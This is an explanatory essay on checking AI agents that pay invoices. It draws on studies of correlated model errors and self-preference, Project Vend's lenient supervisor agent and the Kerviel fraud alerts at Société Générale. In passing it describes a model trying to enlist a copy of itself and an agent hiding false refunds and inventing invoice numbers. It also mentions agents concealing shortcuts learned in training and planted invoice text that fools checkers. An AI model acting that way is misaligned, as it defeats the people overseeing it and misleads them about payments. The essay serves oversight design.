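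AI models don't receive salaries, so the argument applies to them only loosely. The closest equivalent to a salary is the goal in a checker's instructions or training. A model that must review payments and also meet a target for payments cleared has a reason to approve them. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to enlist another copy of itself suggest that two agents might also cooperate without such a target.

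### Project Vend's lenient supervisor

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, run small shops in the company's offices. Claudius gave away too many discounts and free items in the first phase, so the researchers added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive in the second. Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Seymour's approval.

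The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop revenue. A manager who looked only at discounts would have thought the supervision was working well.

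A high approval rate doesn't prove that a checker is careless, because many of the requests might have been reasonable. The shop also got better models and tools in the second phase, so the figures don't isolate the effect of Seymour, the supervisor. Still, Anthropic concluded that Seymour had not helped much and might have made things worse.

For example, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Seymour, another agent, called the idea "Brilliant!" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price turned out differently. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the plan stopped only when another employee told them.

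Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents used the same underlying model. It also suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like a friend than a shopkeeper. A second model with the same training will probably be susceptible to the same kind of pressure. Fixed procedures helped more than Seymour's supervision did. For example, the researchers made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer.

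### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong payments, and the company stops a payment if either objects. A wrong payment gets through only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of wrong payments get through.

If they tend to miss the same payments, the calculation needs another term. For two checkers that each miss a share *p*, and whose misses have a correlation *r*, the share that both miss is:

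*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Wrong payments that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

One checker alone would let 100 through. A second checker would stop 90 of those if it were independent of the first, but only 45 if the correlation between them were 0.5.

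An independent checker can therefore be much less accurate than a correlated one and still be more useful. If the first checker misses 10% of wrong payments and a simple program independently misses 30%, together they miss 10% × 30% = 3%. The program could miss up to 55% before the pair did worse than two checkers that each miss 10% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5.

Adding more checkers of the same kind soon helps very little. Statisticians estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth by dividing its size *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, two checkers are worth 1.3 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and the total never exceeds 2, however many are added.

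### How often models share errors

The correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's strongest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could pick the better answer in 400 pairs with known correct choices. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

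Buying a model from a different company made little difference. Across the six strong models in the test, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's models (0.40). Adjusting for how hard each pair was barely changed the result.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from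 different companies.

The figure was even higher for legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

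Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. On one set of 1,000 questions, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli's equivalent figures for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of questions, so people also share errors, but less than models do. The comparison may favor people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

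These tests used short questions with known answers, so the correlations may differ for invoices. But the direction of the results is consistent enough that a company should expect two strong models to miss many of the same errors.

A weaker model can be a more independent checker. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, strong models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a strong checker misses 10% of wrong payments and a small one misses 34% (the small models' error rate in that test), both would miss about 4.4% of them. Two strong checkers with a correlation of 0.56 would both miss 6.0%. But a checker that is wrong a third of the time would object to about 17 of the invoice agent's 50 good payments each week, and the bookkeeper would soon stop taking its objections seriously.

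### Why models favour answers like their own

A model that reviews another model's work may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions in their own words, and nine other models marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

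To measure how alike two models were, the researchers began with how often they agreed on multiple-choice versions of the questions. More accurate models agree more often just by being right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent checkers that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of cases and both be wrong on 1%, so they should agree on 82%. If two checkers with the same accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of cases. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

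Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model right on 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. These results are correlational, and the researchers point out that proving that similarity raises marks would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

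Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't remove this preference. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models reviewed wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each review started in a fresh session, and the reviewer was not told which model had produced the answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own. At those odds, a reviewer that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

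Switching to another type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two "decision models", which grade work against a list of criteria faster and more cheaply than language models do. The decision models made many of the same errors as the language models, although two products are too few to represent the whole type.

### The case for using the same model

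A second copy of the same model can still find mistakes, because it can do a different job. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives four reasons why this works:

- It can compare several attempts at a task and investigate where they disagree.
- It can concentrate on a single claim in finished work.
- It can look up evidence that the first copy never consulted.
- It can follow a list of checks that people have built up from past failures.

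The invoice agent might treat a reminder as a new invoice because it is working through a full mailbox. Another copy of the agent could check only whether the company has already paid this supplier for this order. The copy will probably find the first payment if it searches the bank's records, but it may well misread the reminder too if it only rereads that.

The best evidence on whether a different model makes a better checker is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. A single review by GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than one by the original model in a fresh session. One review from each model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%.

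The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model. Song also found that the records of the original model's reviews lacked its raw output, and excluded one run whose origin was uncertain, so the result needs repeating.

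Another copy of the agent's model is a poor checker when an attacker or the agent itself is trying to deceive the check. Text planted in an invoice that fools one copy will probably fool the other, so the correlation between their errors comes close to 1 when the company most needs an independent check. And if the agent learned during training to hide its shortcuts, the copy learned to do so too.

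### Matching the checker to the job

A company has four main kinds of checker to choose from:

| Checker | Independence from the agent | Cost | Speed | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | High, if their pay and manager don't depend on the agent's results | About two minutes of work per invoice | Minutes to days | Good with unusual cases; tires of routine ones |
| Fixed program | High, if the agent can't change the program or its data | Work to build and maintain it, then very little | Under a second | Exact on the rules someone wrote, and no help beyond them |
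| Different model | Partial, because strong models share many errors | A fee for each check, and a second supplier to manage | Seconds to minutes | Can read documents, but planted text can mislead it |
| Same model in another role | Lowest | A fee for each check | Seconds to minutes | Same knowledge as the agent, with a narrower task |

The fixed program should come first, because it needs little enough computing power to run on every payment and applies the same rules whatever explanation it receives. It can compare amounts, account numbers and purchase orders, but the company needs a model or a person to judge whether a supplier's letter is a complaint or a reminder.

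A different model is worth using to read documents if it is about as capable as the agent's own. If the company can't manage a second supplier, the same model in a fresh session is better than nothing, provided it looks at the bank's records and the original documents. The company should not count that session's approval as a second signature on a large payment.

The bookkeeper should focus on payments where a mistake would be expensive and the program has no rule to apply, such as the first payment to a new supplier. A person who approves hundreds of routine payments in a row will start to approve them without reading them, so giving the bookkeeper fewer payments may make the check stronger.

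The bookkeeper or the second model should also check the invoice, the order and the bank's records and reach a decision before reading the agent's recommendation. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a chain of reviewers could read one another's conclusions, and the later reviewers merely confirmed what the earlier ones had decided.

The bookkeeper also needs protection from people who want the agent to look successful. If the finance manager's targets include the number of invoices cleared, the bookkeeper should report refusals directly to the owner, and the manager should not be able to overrule a refusal alone. The agent should be able to submit each payment to the bookkeeper only once, with its reasons. Any second request should go to the owner along with the first refusal.

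## Following an alert until it is explained

When a checker raises an alert by objecting to an entry, somebody has to find out what happened. Staff at Société Générale raised dozens of alerts about Jérôme Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008, but closed most of them once Kerviel gave an answer or the odd figure disappeared.

### How many alerts there were

Published counts of the alerts differ. The best figure is 74, from the final report by Société Générale's inspectors, because by then they had also worked out how each alert related to the fraud. They linked 39 directly to it and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. Their interim report, issued three months earlier and attached to the bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008), lists 75 alerts, and Mail & Guardian's *SocGen rogue trader may have had accomplice* (2008) gives the same number. The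 trade-press article *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* gives 93 and attributes it to the bank's report, but neither of the inspectors' two tables adds up to that.

| Check that raised the alert | Alerts | Directly linked | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | 2 | Staff blamed recurring problems with recording trades and waited for the figure to return to normal |
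| Trading results against the accounts | 13 | 12 | Staff accepted Kerviel's explanations, even improbable ones |
| Front-office against back-office records | 10 | 9 | Nobody verified his answers |
| Large changes in the balance sheet | 7 | 0 | Staff only had to confirm that two sets of internal figures agreed |
| Details of individual trades | 6 | 3 | Nobody verified his answers |
| Accounts of the bank against its subsidiaries | 5 | 5 | Staff heard that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
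| Six other checks | 8 | 8 | Various; one of these alerts exposed the fraud |

The inspectors counted only email exchanges that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly. The total therefore leaves out letters from outside the bank and warning signs that only Kerviel's managers saw.

### Why staff closed them

Many alerts ended with an answer that nobody verified. In spring 2007, accountants found differences of €94 million between Kerviel's results and the accounts. He said the entries corrected a valuation error on some lapsed warrants, and provided a description of them in Finnish. According to the judgment of the Paris Tribunal de grande instance (2010), which tried him, the figures in the description matched his story and staff had no time to check the rest.

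Kerviel forged evidence when staff wanted it. That July he forwarded emails that appeared to come from JP Morgan and Deutsche Bank, to explain trades that did not match the books of ClickOptions, the subsidiary he had named as the counterparty. The inspectors found seven forged emails, partly by searching Société Générale's email archive, which had no trace of the supposed originals. Control staff could have requested the same search or written to the supposed senders.

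Staff also often dropped an alert when they were promised a correction. In February 2007 the back office found that one of Kerviel's trades did not match the records of Fimat, the bank's brokerage subsidiary. It dropped the matter after receiving an email that the trade would be cancelled. In May he promised to correct the counterparty on another set of trades and never did.

Some staff had no duty to tell anyone senior. In June 2007 an accountant found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and those of ClickOptions. The accountant asked the operations division for an explanation, as the procedure required, but did not have to tell a manager and did not do so. But telling a manager was not enough by itself. In April and May 2007 staff told the head of Kerviel's desk and the desk head's superior about anomalies that Kerviel had not explained coherently, and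 neither reacted.

About a dozen teams handled the alerts, and Kerviel varied his false trades so that he rarely had to face the same person twice. A team that saw many alerts could also get used to them. The market-risk team raised ten in August 2007 alone and treated them as a computer problem.

The unanswered alerts later counted against the bank. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles cut the damages Kerviel owed the bank to €1 million. Mediapart reports that the court relied largely on the inspectors' report and one by the French banking commission, both of which described repeated alerts that led to no remedy.

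### Two letters from Eurex

Eurex, the German exchange where Kerviel traded many of his futures, had its own record of his trades. On 7 November 2007 it wrote to Société Générale about large positions in two share indices. It asked what the strategy was, why there were so many trades, and why they went through Fimat before reaching the bank's account.

The bank's compliance department forwarded the letter to Kerviel, who drafted the answers. The reply of 20 November said that he used Fimat because he gave his instructions after the market had closed, and that the volumes reflected volatile prices.

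Eurex wrote again on 26 November, pointing out that on 19 October, between 3pm and 5pm, while the market was open, Kerviel had bought more than 6,000 contracts on the German DAX index, worth nearly €1.2 billion. Compliance again used his explanations in its reply, which it sent on 10 December with a copy to his manager as a form of verification. The manager did not react.

The inspectors found that Eurex had misstated the direction of the positions in its letters. Eurex also ignored the bank's offer of a conference call, although it was preparing a third letter when the fraud came to light. But compliance didn't need to settle the argument by letter, because Fimat could have told it how many contracts Kerviel held.

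Fimat opened an internal investigation in November 2007, after average revenue at the desk Kerviel used had tripled from €738,000 in 2006 to €2.2 million that autumn. The investigators suggested contacting Société Générale about the increase, but Fimat's managers thought it was too early.

### The trading assistant

Kerviel had an assistant who entered trades and calculated his daily results. The assistant formally belonged to the operations division, which was independent of the trading desk, and he was supposed to be the first check on Kerviel's work. When something about Kerviel's trades looked wrong, other departments asked the assistant about it.

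In July 2007 the middle office asked the assistant about a difference in the accounts. He asked the trader, Kerviel, and passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged. The middle office had an answer from its own division, but the information still came from Kerviel.

The inspectors found that the assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, although the 115 trades they list are about 11% of the 1,062 they counted. Seven provisions of more than €50 million, which hid Kerviel's profits, were also entered under the assistant's user name. On 31 December 2007 the assistant sent Kerviel an email with the value €1,464,129,513 in its subject line, very close to the hidden profit the inspectors later calculated.

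In February 2008 the inspectors had seen no sign of collusion. By May they reported "indications of internal collusion", but they could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. The assistant denied deliberately taking part in the false entries. In August 2008 investigating magistrates placed him under formal investigation for complicity, and the case against him was later dismissed.

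An honest assistant who relays a trader's answers weakens a check almost as much as a dishonest assistant would. The same can happen if the bookkeeper asks the invoice agent about an odd payment and copies its reply into the alert's record. The record should therefore state where an explanation came from as well as who wrote it down.

### From 7 to 19 January 2008

By the end of 2007, Kerviel had closed his earlier bets and had a profit of about €1.5 billion to hide. He hid it with eight false trades against ClickOptions, a Société Générale subsidiary. To avoid a comparison with the subsidiary's accounts, he had colleagues change the counterparty to Baader, a small German broker, on 3 January. Société Générale had no agreement with Baader to exchange deposits as security, so the risk calculation treated the trades as very risky.

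| January | What staff did | What Kerviel did |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 7 | The risk department saw an exposure to Baader so large that it suspected an error | |
| Tue 8 | A support employee asked him about it and did not understand his answer | Said he owed Baader money and would rebook the trades |
| Wed 9 | A colleague took over and asked him twice to put things right | Cancelled the eight trades that evening |
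| Thu 10 | The exposure had gone, and the risk department closed the alert | Hid the profit with a provision, which his assistant entered |
| Tue 15 | Accounting found the trades again while calculating how much capital the bank needed | Said that accounting had approved them |
| Wed 16 | Accounting found no trace of any approval; operations vouched for the trades, relying on his forged documents | Gave explanations by telephone that an accountant could not follow |
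| Thu 17 | Accounting met him, and finance staff asked for a signed contract | Said the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank |
| Fri 18 | Managers questioned him and planned to call Deutsche Bank | Forwarded a forged email from Deutsche Bank |
| Sat 19 | The trader named in the email denied the trades, and the bank summoned Kerviel back from Normandy | Admitted that the latest trades were false |

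The sources disagree about the last two days. The inspectors place the call on Saturday, while the Tribunal de grande instance dates Kerviel's first admission to Friday afternoon. Even then, he said only that he had been hiding a profit, and staff had to search the records overnight to find the open bets.

The second alert stayed open because accounting was working from a copy of the trade file that it had received on 8 January, the day before Kerviel cancelled the trades, and he could not remove them from that copy. Accounting also needed to know the bank's position on 31 December, so a cancellation on 9 January did not settle the matter. When staff replied that the trades were gone, an employee in accounting kept asking how Kerviel had replaced them.

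The call to Deutsche Bank depended partly on luck, because the manager who suggested it knew the trader there personally. But anyone could have called Baader on 8 January, when its name was already on the alert.

Kerviel built the whole €49 billion position between 2 and 18 January, while these emails went back and forth, and he was still trading at 8:15 pm on the 18th. If he had bought at a steady pace, about €23 billion of it would have come after the risk department closed the first alert.

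### When an alert may close

An alert should stay open until a source outside the agent's influence explains it, even if the anomaly disappears. The risk department closed its alert because the eight trades had gone, although nobody had found out why they had been there.

To apply this rule, a company has to keep a copy of the original anomaly where the agent cannot change it. The explanation then has to account for the amount and date in that copy. If the agent later corrects the entry, the alert stays open until the correction is explained too.

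Suppose the daily comparison shows a €4,200 payment at the bank that is missing from the ledger. The invoice agent sees the alert and adds an entry, so the next comparison shows no mismatch. The agent may have recorded a valid payment late, or it may have mistaken a reminder for a new invoice, paid it, and made up an invoice number. To find out, the bookkeeper asks the supplier what the company owed. If the supplier confirms that the payment was for a genuine unpaid invoice, the alert can close. If the supplier says the company paid twice, the bookkeeper has the explanation but should open a separate task to recover the money.

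The outside source can be a fixed program instead of a person. For example, a program can attribute a €0.35 difference to the bank's published fee of €0.35, as long as the agent cannot edit the program or the fee. Without such programs, the bookkeeper would spend the day checking trivial differences.

Some alerts will have no explanation that anyone can confirm. The bookkeeper should report these to the company's owner as unexplained, so that a second alert of the same kind gets more attention than the first.

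### Who is responsible for an open alert

An alert also needs one named person to pursue it and a date by which somebody more senior takes over. For the small company, the path might be:

| Deadline | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The gate, which the IT provider maintains | Save copies of the entries and hold further payments to that supplier |
| End of the working day | Bookkeeper | Ask the bank or the supplier, using contact details from the original contract |
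| Two working days | Company's owner | Decide whether to stop all the agent's payments |
| Five working days | Outside accountant | Stop the payments if they are still running, and examine the agent's entries |

The second deadline depends on how much the company can afford to lose. The gate lets through at most €60,000 a day, so a fault that affects every supplier could cost €120,000 in two days. A company that could not afford that loss should give the owner one day.

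Whoever takes over an alert must keep counting its age from when it was first raised and keep asking the original question. The first employee had asked Kerviel to explain the trades, but the one who took over on 9 January asked him to correct them.

Some alerts should go straight to the owner, such as those involving more than €10,000 and the third in a month about the same agent or supplier, even if the first two have been closed. At Société Générale, three teams raised five alerts about Kerviel's trades in January 2007, when his hidden bet on the DAX was still below €1 billion. A rule like this could have brought his name to a senior manager. It might also have brought up many other names, but we can't tell because the inspectors did not publish the number of alerts for other traders.

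### More alerts than people to check them

Following up every alert takes staff. Société Générale's middle office was short of people throughout 2007, while the desk's trading volume doubled. A company with many agents could also have too few people to check its alerts. Because wrong payments are rare, even accurate monitoring could produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a large company runs 1,000 copies of the invoice agent, which together make 10,000 payments a day, and 10 of those payments are wrong. A monitor flags 9 of the 10, but also flags 2% of the 9,990 good payments, or about 200. The reviewers get about 209 alerts a day, and only about 1 in 23 is for a wrong payment. Four reviewers who can each check ten alerts a day properly can handle 40 of them.

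What they find depends on which 40 they choose:

| How the reviewers choose | Wrong payments found per day | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.7 | None |
| Largest amount first | 1.7 | Wrong payments are no larger than good ones |
| One supplier at a time | 4.5 | The alerts concern 80 suppliers, and one call settles all of a supplier's alerts |
| Those that also fail a second, independent test, then others at random | 7.3 | The test catches 80% of the wrong payments and flags 10% of the good ones |

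In the last row, the second test picks out about 27 alerts, of which 7 are real. The reviewers can check all 27 and use the other 13 checks on a random selection of the rest. Those random checks rarely find anything, but they show whether the second test consistently misses some kinds of real alert. The gain would be much smaller if the second test often made the same mistakes as the monitor, as two strong language models often do.

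Investigating the alerts with the largest amounts first would have worked well at Société Générale, where one alert in July 2007 concerned a €7 billion trade with a placeholder as the counterparty. This approach works badly against an agent that splits a payment into small parts. It also requires staff to take large amounts seriously. In January 2008, the risk department thought the exposure to Baader was probably a mistake because it was so large.

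Making the monitor less sensitive can also help reviewers find more wrong payments. Suppose the company adjusts it to flag only 0.3% of good payments, and it now catches 7 of the 10 wrong ones instead of 9. It then raises 37 alerts a day, which the reviewers can check in full. They find 7 wrong payments, compared with an average of 1.7 when they chose at random from the longer list.

With the original monitor, the reviewers would leave 169 alerts unchecked every day. If these alerts expire after a week, the company is again closing them because they have disappeared. It should hold the payments concerned until someone can check them, or run fewer agents.

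### Required absence

In December 1996, the US Federal Reserve advised banks to keep employees in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. The aim was to expose frauds that need daily upkeep. During the absence, the employee must not work remotely, and a colleague has to do the daily work so that pending transactions go through.

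Kerviel took four days of leave in 2007. Four times, the head of his desk formally raised his reluctance to take holidays. Kerviel repeatedly referred to his father's death, and the desk head accepted that explanation.

The less often false entries need attention, the longer an absence must be to expose them. Klein often had to postpone his false trades at Macquarie every day, so two or three days away could have exposed them. But staff at Société Générale did not try to confirm some of Kerviel's false trades for about 25 days, so he could have entered new ones just before a two-week holiday and returned more than a week before anyone checked them. So an absence is a reliable test only if it lasts longer than the longest gap between an entry and the first check on it, or if the stand-in confirms all the open entries on the first day.

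### What the equivalent for an agent would find

McCallum suggested clearing an agent's memory from time to time or replacing the agent with a new bot. A company could also suspend the agent. The earlier example of the invoice agent is a useful test of these ideas. That agent kept postponing €21,000 of false refunds because it was instructed to leave no overdue items.

| Measure | Who moves the refund dates | What the company would probably find |
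|---|---|---|
| Clear the agent's memory | The same agent | Nothing |
| Substitute another model | The new model, under the same instructions | Something only if the new model questions the refunds |
| Suspend the agent | Nobody | Refunds of €21,000 that are due but have not arrived |
| Suspend only its right to change entries | Nobody | The same, while the agent continues to pay invoices |

Clearing the memory fails because the agent can still read the refunds in the ledger and still has instructions to move them. Clearing could help if the agent had stored a false belief, such as that a certain supplier always sends duplicates, and kept acting on it. The company should save a copy of the memory first, because it may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

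A different model is closer to a colleague who takes over a desk, but a colleague would probably ask why the same refunds were always due tomorrow. A model instructed to continue the work may not ask. The company can improve the test by having the new model list every open entry and find support for each one in the bank's and suppliers' records before it processes anything.

Suspending the agent exposes the false refunds, whatever its reasons for entering them, because it can no longer postpone their due dates. If the company suspends the agent on a Thursday, the refunds fall due on Friday, and that day's comparison with the bank shows that the money hasn't arrived. The suspension has to cover every copy of the agent, any other agents it can instruct and its scheduled jobs. The bookkeeper would have to process the invoices in the meantime.

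The last measure in the table avoids most of that work. The company could block the invoice agent from changing existing entries for two weeks, several times a year, without telling it in advance. Genuine corrections would go through the bookkeeper during those weeks. This is easy to do in software, whereas a bank can hardly stop a trader from cancelling or postponing anything while still letting them trade. Refunds dated 30 days ahead could come due after the block ends, so the bookkeeper still needs the weekly list of future-dated entries.

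## Testing the separation and weighing its cost

If a two-week block on changes exposes false refunds, the company learns that its other checks had missed them. A deliberate test could have shown this earlier. But both testing and separation cost money, so a company first needs to know whether segregation of duties reduces losses. The evidence from banks is weaker than the number of inquiry reports suggests.

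### What the loss data can show

Inquiries follow large losses, so they miss the trader whom a trade confirmation stopped on the first day and the one who hid a loss, won the money back and was never caught. In *The Return of the Rogue* (2009), Krawiec notes that losses large enough to prompt an outside investigation are rare, and that a handful of well-known cases provide most of the independent information.

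Offices with poor separation and no losses are also missing. To estimate how much Barings and Daiwa raised their risk by giving one person both jobs, someone would have to know how many other offices, such as the small brokers in Singapore, did the same without losses.

The banks also commissioned many of the reports. PwC reviewed Société Générale's controls for a committee of the bank's independent directors, but it did not investigate the fraud or who was responsible. It based its diagnosis largely on the work of the bank's own inspectors, so its agreement with them adds little evidence that they were right.

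The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, has data on many more cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own employers. ACFE compares the median loss at organisations that had each of 18 controls with the median at those that did not. These are seven of them:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
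|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
| Data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

Segregation of duties is not among the 18 controls. The other figures are hard to interpret because a code of conduct appears to work as well as surprise audits. The more likely explanation is that organisations with a written code are better run in other ways.

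The survey also includes only frauds that someone detected, which can make a control look better than it is. Suppose companies without a control find three frauds, of $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000. Similar companies with the control find the same three, plus two small ones of $20,000 and $30,000. The median loss falls from $150,000 to $100,000, although the three larger frauds cost just as much. The survey can also make a control look worse than it is, because frauds that the control prevented never enter the data.

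Neither the inquiries nor ACFE's survey can show how much segregation of duties reduces losses. Measuring that would require comparing similar offices, some with divided duties and some without, and finding a way to count the losses that nobody found. The trading cases do show in detail how each false entry survived. At Allfirst, for example, one telephone call to a supposed counterparty would have exposed a false option at any time in four years. That is good evidence that an independent check can work, but it doesn't show how often such checks succeed.

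### Krawiec's rival explanation

Most inquiries blame weak controls and recommend stronger ones. In *Accounting for Greed*, Krawiec argues that controls stay weak at firms that know the danger because managers have decided to tolerate some rule-breaking for the profit it brings.

Traders typically received 10% to 12% of their net profits as a bonus. Suppose a trader makes a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $10 million, keeps 10% of a win and pays nothing towards a loss. On average, the trader gains $500,000 and the bank loses $500,000 after paying the bonus. Supervisors whose pay rises with the desk's profits have a similar reason to like the bet. Successful traders also get less scrutiny, which makes it easier for them to take the risks that keep them successful.

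Krawiec argues that a system that caught every unauthorised trade would be extremely expensive. Besides requiring software and staff, it could reduce profits, because the appetite for risk that leads some traders to break limits also makes traders profitable. The investment bank Salomon Brothers tried to change its traders' incentives after large losses in 1994. It paid some staff up to half their salary and bonus in shares they could not sell for five years. Twenty of its 200 managing directors left, and it dropped the plan.

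Krawiec later found more support for this view in what banks had ignored. Kerviel's reported earnings grew sixfold in a year and made up 59% of his desk's total. Jett's false profits made up 45% of Kidder's profits for 1993. In May 2002 a board committee at NAB discussed the Allfirst losses and concluded that NAB's own value-at-risk figures protected the bank. Yet NAB had so little confidence in those figures that it let the currency options desk exceed the limits based on them. Krawiec warns that compliance of this kind can be cosmetic and give a false sense of security.

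This explanation has the same evidence problem as the one it challenges. Nobody has counted the traders whose profits grew sixfold for honest reasons. Krawiec infers what managers decided mostly from how implausible their ignorance looks, and the earlier article calls for testing the theory with data.

*Internal and external approaches to controlling rogue behaviour* goes further, arguing that controls imposed on traders from outside are inherently flawed because markets keep changing and firms need to innovate. It proposes that traders take responsibility themselves. A company can't rely on that remedy for an agent whose behaviour changes with the wording of its instructions.

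### What Kerviel's managers knew

Kerviel's case has tested the incentive explanation in court. He has claimed his supervisors knew about his bets, as AFP reported in 2018, but the bank denies it. Société Générale's *Kerviel case* (2016) quotes him telling investigators, before he changed his defence, that the bank did not know about his positions because he had covered them up. The bank admits its controls had weaknesses but says they failed because of his deliberate fraud.

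French courts ruled on different parts of the dispute over nine years:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Paris court of appeal | Upheld his conviction and ordered him to pay €4.9 billion |
| March 2014 | Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases | Upheld the conviction, but sent the damages back for a new decision |
| June 2016 | Paris labour tribunal | Found his dismissal unjustified and awarded him about €455,000 |
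| September 2016 | Versailles court of appeal | Cut the damages to €1 million |
| December 2018 | Paris court of appeal | Overturned the labour tribunal's award |
| March 2021 | Cour de cassation | Rejected his appeal against the 2018 ruling |

The Versailles court cut the compensation Kerviel owed to €1 million without reducing its estimate of the loss. Dezeuze (2016), in *Faute contre fraude*, explains that before 2014 a French criminal court could not reduce compensation for a deliberate property crime on the ground that the victim had been careless. With that rule gone, the court could consider the bank's faults, and it found that they had played a decisive part in the loss. In passages that Kerviel's lawyers later quoted to the Cour de cassation (2021), it attributed these faults to managers' choices to favour risk-taking and profit, and not just to isolated lapses. That is close to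 Krawiec's explanation. Société Générale instead called the €1 million decision realistic given what Kerviel could pay.

The same court rejected the idea that the bank was behind the bets. Dufour (2016), in *Affaire Kerviel*, quotes the court as saying that Kerviel could not explain why the bank would have wanted such insane risks, or why he had gone to such lengths to hide them.

According to Mediapart, the labour tribunal had found more narrowly that the bank had known since at least April 2007 that Kerviel was exceeding his limits. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2018), in *Arrêt du 19 décembre 2018*, overturned this finding because it was bound by the criminal courts' earlier finding that he hid his actions from the bank. The 2018 and 2021 rulings therefore settle the law but add little evidence about what managers knew. In both, the judges accepted that serious control failures had made the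 fraud possible.

Krawiec concedes there is no evidence that Kerviel's superiors directly knew of his overnight bets. But emails show that his immediate superior knew of some early unauthorised positions within the trading day and accepted them. Managers most likely tolerated small breaches, ran controls too weak to find large ones, and did not know about the €49 billion.

### What each explanation predicts

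If missing checks cause the losses, adding them should help at any bank. But if the cause is managers' incentives, a new check will work only until it limits profit. Managers will then overrule it, leave it short of staff or put off repairing it. Spending on compliance would rise and losses would hardly fall.

Allfirst refused to pay for a separate data feed, and Macquarie was slow to fix known weaknesses. Both cases fit the second prediction. The call to Deutsche Bank fits the first, because it exposed Kerviel's false trades within a day while his reported results were still excellent. Both explanations can be right, since a check needs to exist and somebody has to want to know the result.

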